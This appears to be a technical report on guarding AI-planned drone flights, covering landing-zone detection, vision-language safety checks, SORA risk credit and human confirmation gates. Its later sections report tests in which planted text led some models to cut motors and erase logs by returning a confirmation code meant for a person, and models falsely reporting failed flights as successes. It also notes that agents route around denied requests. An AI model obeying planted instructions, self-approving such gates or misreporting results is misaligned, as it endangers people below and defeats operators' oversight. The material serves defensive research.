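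*Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) describes software that labels every pixel and sorts the labels into three groups. Grass and walkways are safe, hazards are unsafe, and roads are safe only if no hazard is nearby. To allow for sensor noise and model errors, the software puts a buffer around each hazard and rejects any stretch of road that a buffer touches. This will sometimes reject a usable site, which is reasonable if another one is available. Treating walkways as safe is more questionable, since people are likely to walk onto them while the drone descends.

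Some hazards are easier to infer from context than to find in a picture. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (2026) gives a model aerial images of possible landing sites along with information about nearby places. One test question also includes the time, 9 a.m. on a Thursday, and the fact that a football match is taking place nearby. Such details can indicate whether a playing field is empty or crowded. But the system doesn't yet run on board, and someone has to supply the information about the match.

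### LLM-Land

Cai, Wu and Zhou (2025), in *LLM-Land*, use a language model to decide how much room a landing drone should leave around an obstacle. The system works in four steps:

1. A vision model turns the camera image into a short caption.
2. The software finds the three most relevant passages in a small store of safety information, such as the distance to keep from a pedestrian.
3. A small language model reads the caption and the passages, and returns two values: whether the obstacle can move, and a minimum altitude.
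4. A conventional planner recalculates the landing path so that it avoids the unsafe region.

In a simulated open field, a human figure moved unpredictably near the landing point. A landing counted as a success if the drone touched down within 0.5 m of the target and stayed at least 1 m from the figure. The conventional planner succeeded in 34% of 50 trials and LLM-Land in 96%. Adding a language model without the stored safety information cut the success rate to 6%, because the model's inconsistent answers disrupted the planner. In separate tests, LLM-Land succeeded in 94% of trials in the open field but only 74% in a simulated town.

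A bigger language model didn't help. The smallest answered in about 1.5 seconds and succeeded in 94% of trials, while the slowest took 2.3 seconds and succeeded in 60%. Even in 1.5 seconds, a person can walk 2 m, twice the distance the drone had to keep.

Cai and colleagues also flew a real drone indoors past a manikin sitting on a chair. A motion-capture system tracked the flight, and a laptop on the ground ran the reasoning. The drone recognised the obstacle, climbed over it and landed safely. If a real person had been in the chair, the drone would have avoided a collision by flying over that person, which the US rule restricts. LLM-Land can tell a person from a rock, but a developer would still have to add the rule about whom the drone may fly over.

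Captions also lose information. The caption "A person near a bench" doesn't include the distance to the person in metres, and Cai and colleagues list this lack of precise geometry among the system's limitations.

### Checking a delivery area

Before dropping a parcel, a drone has to check for more than people. In *See&Say*, Ghazanfari and Wei (2026) used recorded video of three suburban scenes to test several ways of judging whether a marked delivery pad was safe.

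| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Detector limited to the ten VisDrone classes | 48.3% |
| Same detector, given a list of every object in the scene | 91.6% |
| See&Say, one frame | 95.8% |
| See&Say, five frames | 97.5% |

The first detector failed because a garden contains many hazards outside its ten classes. The second did much better, but no delivery company could list everything in a customer's garden in advance. See&Say uses a vision-language model, OpenAI's o3, to improve the list based on the pictures and to judge whether the pad is safe. The model can recognise a danger when people are standing around the pad or walking towards it, even if nobody is on it yet.

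Ghazanfari and Wei also measured how much of the unsafe ground each method marked. Detectors limited to the ten classes almost never marked safe ground as unsafe, and over 95% of what they marked was correct. But they found only 8% of the unsafe area, so a developer who looked only at false alarms would have chosen the worst method. See&Say found 87%, though it also marked 11% of the safe ground as unsafe.

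The evidence is limited to 120 frames. See&Say is also too slow for continuous use. Ghazanfari and Wei suggest running it about every 15 seconds, which they consider enough for a delivery. Someone could walk 21 m between runs, so a faster detector should run continuously until the parcel is on the ground.

### RoboSafe

*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guard for robots that writes its own checks. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the objects in the camera image with properties such as whether they are sharp. The software then finds the most similar earlier experiences in its memory. The model uses these to write a short logical test in Python, which ordinary software runs. For example, turning on a microwave is fine if it contains food, but the test should block the action if there is a metal fork inside.

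A second part of the system checks the robot's recent actions to see whether a required step came first, whether a follow-up step happened in time, and whether two linked steps happened back to back. If the robot has left out a step, the guard adds it. On a drone, the first check could require the drone to look at the landing area before releasing a parcel, and the second could require it to confirm that the parcel had gone.

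The researchers tested RoboSafe with three robot agents in a simulated household. The agents carried out 84% of hazardous orders without a guard and 5% with RoboSafe, while their success at ordinary tasks fell only from 96% to 89%. A competing guard, ThinkSafe, did nearly as well on hazardous orders but let the agents complete just 24% of ordinary tasks. RoboSafe was much weaker on longer tasks with hazards that develop over time, where it raised the share of safe plans from 10% to only 37%.

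The researchers also stopped a real robot arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a block on a figure lying below. They did not test the guard on drones. They report that it added only about 0.02 seconds per action, which seems too short to include the call to the vision-language model. A drone developer would need to measure the whole delay.

RoboSafe adds new tests to its memory if they run without an error, but such a test can still be wrong. If a detector labels people as "pedestrian" and the test looks for "person", the test will never block anything. A developer should try each new test on pictures with known answers before the guard reuses it.

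### What SORA gives credit for

Regulators already give some credit for watching the ground. European operators use SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) to apply for many flights that are too risky for the basic rules. The current version, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

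SORA first gives a flight a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size and top speed and the number of people per square kilometre. A drone up to 1 m across with a top speed of 25 m/s is in class 5 over a typical suburb. The operator can then subtract points for safety measures.

| Measure | Points subtracted |
|---|---|
| Most people are indoors, and the drone is unlikely to break through a roof | 1 or 2 |
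| The flight takes place when and where fewer people are present | 1 or 2 |
| The crew or system observes the ground and steers away from people | 1 |
| The drone does less harm on impact, for example because it has a parachute | 1 or 2 |

Observing the ground would move the suburban flight from class 5 to class 4. In airspace with few other aircraft, that would lower the required safety assurance level from IV to III on a six-level scale.

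To earn the point, the crew or system must observe the vast majority of the ground under the flight, and the pilot must change course to reduce the number of people at risk. If the operator uses cameras, they must allow "reliable detection of uninvolved people". EASA doesn't define "reliable" with a number. One point generally corresponds to a 90% reduction in risk, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. If a detector finds 95% of people and the drone can steer around them nine times out of ten, the reduction is only

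0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86%.

The UK's version, the CAA's *M1C*, has nearly the same requirements, but applicants must provide evidence that the procedures meet them, whereas EASA accepts a declaration. For cameras, EASA lets national authorities decide what evidence they need. The UK also expects a backup procedure in case the technology fails.

Under both versions, ground observation counts only at the lowest level of robustness, while choosing a better time to fly can count for twice as much. EASA's example is flying over a market square when it is not crowded, so an operator filming there may gain more by flying outside market hours than by adding a detector.

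*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) noted that SORA gave no credit for camera-based emergency landing because nobody had defined clear requirements for it. SORA's current list still has no separate entry for it, although authorities can accept measures that are not on it.

### What no camera can show

Better detectors would help with people, vehicles and windows. They wouldn't help with facts that leave no trace in the picture.

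| Question | What a camera can show | What the guard still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person taking part in the flight? | A high-visibility vest | A list of participants and a way to identify them |
| Has this person consented? | A gesture at close range | A record of what they agreed to |
| Does this window belong to the customer? | Where the window is | The customer's address and a property map |
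| Why is the drone following someone? | A person running | The purpose, from someone the guard can trust |
| Who approved this delivery? | A marked pad | An authorisation that matches the parcel |

EASA's guidance requires people involved in a flight to give informed consent and agree explicitly to take part. Anyone can put on a vest, so treating one as proof of consent would let a bystander count as a participant. A vision-language model might guess plausibly why someone is there, but the runner in the park could look the same whether or not she had hired the drone.

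The guard should therefore use the camera only to find people, and rely on records such as the consent record to decide what the drone may do near them.

### The privacy cost of looking

A drone has to watch for people to avoid them, even on flights that would otherwise need no camera. Tilting the camera forward to cover the fall area also brings more gardens and windows into view. SORA does not cover privacy, so an operator could earn SORA credit for observing the ground with a system that records everyone below.

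A safety check needs much less detail than a film. In the 640-pixel picture of the playing field from 15 m, a face spans about 5 pixels, too few for the face detector in BLINDSPOT, which needs about 20. A developer could give the guard its own low-resolution wide-angle camera, process the pictures on board and keep only people's positions, for a few seconds. The planner would receive "two people, 12 m ahead" instead of an image.

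See&Say, one of the more capable systems, depends on models that run on outside servers, so a delivery company using it would send pictures of customers' gardens to other companies. RoboSafe, another of the more capable systems, stores descriptions of what the robot observes in long-term memory, which on a drone could become a record of people's homes and habits.

Some rules also need more personal data than others. A guard needs only a person's position to keep the drone from flying over them. To time how long the drone follows someone during one flight, the guard can give that person a temporary number and delete it after landing. Storing faces to enforce a weekly limit is much more intrusive.

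## When does human confirmation stop a harmful command?

When rules and camera images aren't enough to determine whether a command is harmful, the guard can use a confirmation gate, which holds the command until someone approves it. The gate fails if the request for approval never reaches a person, or if it reaches someone who has stopped reading these requests.

### A confirmation that no person saw

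Ramos Silva and Burke tested a confirmation step as part of 1,010 simulated DroneServer flights. Eleven core models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each flew eight missions, usually five times each on ArduPilot and PX4. The remaining flights covered other models and longer missions. On six routine missions, eight of the eleven core models passed at least 90% of their trials on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. If the first mission's ten-second hold also counts, only one model reached 90% on ArduPilot and three did on PX4.

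One of the two missions that tested safety ordered the drone to fly to a point 50 km away, far outside the geofence. Models declined the order in 48 of the 110 trials, and the server blocked it in the rest.

For the other safety mission, the researchers planted text in the model's input with instructions to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 m and erase the flight logs. The server rejected every climb because nothing can override its altitude limit, but it allows motor cuts and log erasure after confirmation. When a model first requests one of these, the server replies with an "are you sure?" message that explains the consequence and includes a random one-time code. The command runs if the same client soon repeats it with that code and the same arguments.

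This message goes back to the model, and no person sees it. With reasoning off, xAI's Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, and erased the logs in six. With reasoning on, it refused every time. Two models outside the core group, one with 235 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, also returned the code, so size alone didn't prevent the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cut the motors once without a code, through an emergency-stop command that did not yet require one. The simulated aircraft was on the ground and disarmed in the core trials, but the same command would make a drone in flight fall.

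The code stops some mistakes. The server rejected every invented code, including one in the planted text, and a single accidental request from a model will not cut the motors. But a model that keeps following planted instructions can read the code and send it back. Ramos Silva and Burke propose a second step on a channel that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but they have not built it.

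If the planner writes the text beside the confirmation button, a manipulated planner could describe a motor cut as a routine landing. Models reported 62 failed flights as successes, and 34 of those reports had no support in anything the server had told the model. The guard should therefore write the text itself, using the command's actual arguments.

### Which commands should wait?

DroneServer asks for confirmation before running commands such as cutting the motors, disarming in the air, erasing logs or changing a safety-related setting. How it handles a command also depends partly on the aircraft's state. For example, when telemetry is out of date, the server refuses commands that start motion but still accepts those that recover the aircraft.

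The confirmation gate does not account for the scene because the server cannot observe it. A better gate would also hold commands for confirmation when the guard detects people below or a window in close view, or when the guard cannot check for them.

A gate that checks each command separately can still miss harm that builds up over several steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example from office software in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved both the tool and the recipient.

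A roof inspection could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the customer has permission to photograph only the gutter, but the planner zooms in on a neighbour's bedroom and later requests approval to send the "inspection photos". To catch this, the gate would need information about what the photos show and how the drone took them.

Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps this kind of record for files and labels each proposed action as allowed, violating or unknown. It detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke the user's rules. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

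*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to do something when someone denies a request. A planner that may not hover at a window might instead fly slowly back and forth past it. The operator's refusal should therefore cover the result, such as any close view of that window, as well as the single tool call.

### What the person needs to see

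Hossain and colleagues also tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen for 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
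| The same facts as the full log, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. The adjusted approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

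For the groundskeeper's film, a question such as "Allow flight to these coordinates at 15 m?" would be almost useless. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. A better question would appear beside a live picture and read:

"About 300 people are on the field. The drone would fly above them for three minutes. Trees hide the north end. If you do not answer within 30 seconds, the drone will fly home."

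This tells the operator what is happening now, what the command would do, what the guard cannot check, and what happens by default. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments on showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. This information generally helped people respond to a system's proposals without adding to their workload, but the results varied between tasks.

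However, the screen should probably leave out the planner's opinion that the flight is safe. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people in a simulated drone-strike task decided whether targets were enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

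The participants had already given their own answers, so asking for a person's judgement first is not enough protection. The task was deliberately difficult, with each image shown for less than a second at first, and it did not model real military procedure. A person standing beside a field has a much easier question to answer, but one watching a blurry video may be nearly as unsure as the participants.

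### Time, battery and silence

Suppose a drone can hover for 30 minutes and each confirmation takes 33.2 seconds, the median for Hossain and colleagues' best screen. Ten confirmations would use five and a half minutes, or 18% of the battery. During one confirmation, a person walking at 1.4 m/s could cover 46 m, so the picture the operator approved may be out of date. Approvals should expire quickly, and the guard should check the scene again just before it lets the command through.

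The longest the drone can afford to wait is

t = (B − H − R) / c,

where B is the charge left, H the charge needed to fly home, R the reserve and c the charge used per minute of hovering. With 40% left, 15% needed to get home, a 20% reserve and 3.3% used per minute, the drone can wait for about a minute and a half.

The guard also needs a default in case nobody answers. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared several arrangements in a simulation where 41 people each supervised four drones. The drones classified targets as friendly, neutral or enemy, and were right about 92% of the time. In one version, a classification took effect only if the person consented. In another, it took effect automatically, and the person could change it afterwards.

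Overall accuracy was almost the same with consent (89.1%) as with a veto (88.5%). But participants corrected fewer of the drones' mistakes when they had only a veto, and the researchers suspect complacency was the reason. Participants also had to choose a route free of enemies at the end of each mission.

| Arrangement | Targets correctly identified | Wrong routes chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Person classifies without help | 84.3% | 9.8% |
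| Drone suggests an answer | 85.0% | 0% |
| Drone's answer waits for consent | 89.1% | 2.4% |
| Drone's answer takes effect unless changed | 88.5% | 4.9% |

The route results are weak evidence because they come from only seven mistakes. Still, consent seems the better basis for a potentially harmful command, and silence should count as refusal. Actions that reduce danger should not wait for confirmation. DroneServer, for example, never requires a code for an emergency landing or return.

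A drone can also cause harm by where it waits for confirmation. If it hovers outside a bedroom until it gets permission to film there, it is already intruding. The guard should request confirmation before take-off when it can, because waiting on the ground uses little battery and puts nobody at risk.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

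When asked to confirm a harmful command, only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because the study supports its decision to replace most prompts with that check. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But the decline during a session is still a concern for any drone system that requires human approval at every step.

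Testers also added little to the automated check, catching only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. They might have done better with information that the check lacked. A drone operator beside a playing field may have such information, because they can see whether anyone is there.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn confirmation off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 damage reports, and 80 of these involved automatic approval. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

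The best remedy is to ask the operator for confirmation less often. In the earlier person-detector example, 49 of 68 alarms were false. If every alarm prompted a confirmation request, the operator would soon learn to press "yes" automatically. The guard should first try to resolve the alarm itself, for example by tilting the camera, and request confirmation only if that fails.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes risk-based screening as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but reports finding no product that uses it. Anthropic's check seems close to this approach because it allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

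*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, so a long record of approvals is not a good reason to stop asking for confirmation. The paper also suggests that prompts show whether an action is reversible. This would suit drones well, because their actions range from taking a photograph, which can be redone, to dropping a parcel, which can't be undone.

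### Automation bias and training

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Holbrook and colleagues' results show that this bias can be strong when people are unsure, but other evidence is more encouraging.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of similar members of the public. Their training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it.

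Training may also help with only part of the problem. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but did not help them notice problems the system had failed to report. A drone operator could therefore learn to question a prompt and still miss a crowd that the guard did not flag.

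### When should a search drone ask?

In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) propose detailed rules for when search-and-rescue drones should refer a decision to people. Their system, CAIRN, estimates the probability that each of five search strategies will find a missing person, and updates these estimates when a drone finds a clue.

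Suppose searching the region around the person's last known position has a 65% probability and searching the waterways has 12%. A drone may act alone within the leading strategy or switch to it, but needs approval to switch away from it. If a drone finds the missing child's red hat in a lake, CAIRN raises the waterways estimate to

P_new = (1 + γ)P / (1 + γP),

where P is the old probability and γ the strength of the evidence. In Cleland-Huang and colleagues' example, a red hat has a γ of 0.8, which gives

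(1.8 × 0.12) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 20%.

The probability of the region search falls to 59%, but it is still the most likely strategy, so the drone must ask the operator before it moves to the lake. When several strategies are almost equally likely, a drone may switch between them without asking, but it must tell the operator.

CAIRN also compares the resources an action would use with its likely benefit. In one example, a drone spots a blurry red object in a tree. Checking it would take about two minutes, so the drone goes ahead. If an action would use too many resources for the expected benefit, the drone saves the image and location for people or the swarm's planning software to consider.

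Three language-model "advocates" then review the plan for safety, ethical and regulatory problems. If the plan would send a drone across protected airspace to investigate a capsized boat, the regulatory advocate might oppose the flight while the ethical one supports it. When the advocates cannot agree, an operator decides. The operator sees the clue's image and location, the plan and the reasons for it, and the estimated cost.

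This is a sensible way to involve people only in difficult decisions, but the strategy and cost rules protect the search more than bystanders. A region search that passes low over a picnic would not trigger the strategy rule. The three advocates might object, since they can draw on the US rules about flying over people, but if all of them overlooked the picnic, the system would not ask the operator to confirm the command.

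The researchers ran the tests only in simulation and set many of the probabilities by hand. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, and five stages run before the operator is asked, so a drone might wait around three minutes before anyone knew it needed a decision.

### Who should confirm?

An operator who is asked to confirm a command can correct a planner that has chosen the wrong field or height, but operators make mistakes too. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) lists poor visibility, lost spatial awareness, distraction and recklessness among the causes of bad commands. Its system treats an operator's input as a request for a manoeuvre instead of carrying it out directly. The operator's confirmation should likewise not override the guard's other rules.

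Confirmation by the operator won't stop a harmful command if the operator intends the harm. A man using his drone to follow a runner in the park would confirm every flight, just as a pilot can dismiss DJI's airspace warnings. To protect the runner, someone other than the operator has to decide whether to allow the flight.

| Who confirms | What they can catch | Main weakness | If the operator means harm |
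|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The planner's mistakes | Fatigue and a limited view | No protection |
| Second person on site | Mistakes by the planner or operator | May rely on the same screen or defer to the operator | Helps if they are independent and can refuse |
| Remote supervisor | Mistakes across several drones | Depends on the drone's sensors and has limited time | Helps if the operator cannot bypass them |
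| Someone who approves the plan in advance | Problems with the purpose, place or payload | Cannot know who will turn up | Helps if the operator has not lied about the purpose |
| Affected person | Filming or following they do not want | May be hard to reach or under pressure | Strongest protection, if they can refuse freely |

Two people don't necessarily catch more dangerous commands than one. If two of Anthropic's testers had judged the dangerous command independently, at least one would have refused it about 25% of the time, compared with 13.6% for one tester. But people who share a screen may make the same mistake. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems and follow wrong automated instructions. The second person should therefore look at something else, such as the landing area, while the operator watches the screen.

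A remote supervisor is more independent, but cannot watch many drones closely. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones, but control the missions and payloads of no more than three. If each drone needed a 33-second decision every five minutes, nine drones would take nearly all the supervisor's time. The drone also needs a default action for when it loses its connection to the supervisor.

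Advance approval gives people time to think. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully. For a roof inspection, someone could approve the time, the flight area, the camera directions and who receives the pictures. The guard would then need to request approval again only if the plan or the scene changed.

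Someone who approved a command last week cannot know whether anyone is below the drone today, so the guard should still check the scene. The approver also needs a reason to care about outsiders, because a manager who wants the inspection finished might approve views of a neighbour's bedroom as readily as the operator would.

The affected person knows best whether they want a drone to film or follow them. Their consent works well for an athlete or a homeowner, although an abusive partner may force someone to agree. Consent does not work for a crowd, because one spectator cannot accept a risk on behalf of everyone else, so the drone needs to meet the rules on flying over people or keep its distance.

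A hobbyist flying alone usually has no supervisor or independent colleague. If the affected person has not agreed either, the guard can get confirmation only from the operator. It should then refuse commands whose main danger is the operator's own intent, such as following a stranger. DroneServer already allows no confirmation to override its fence or altitude limit.
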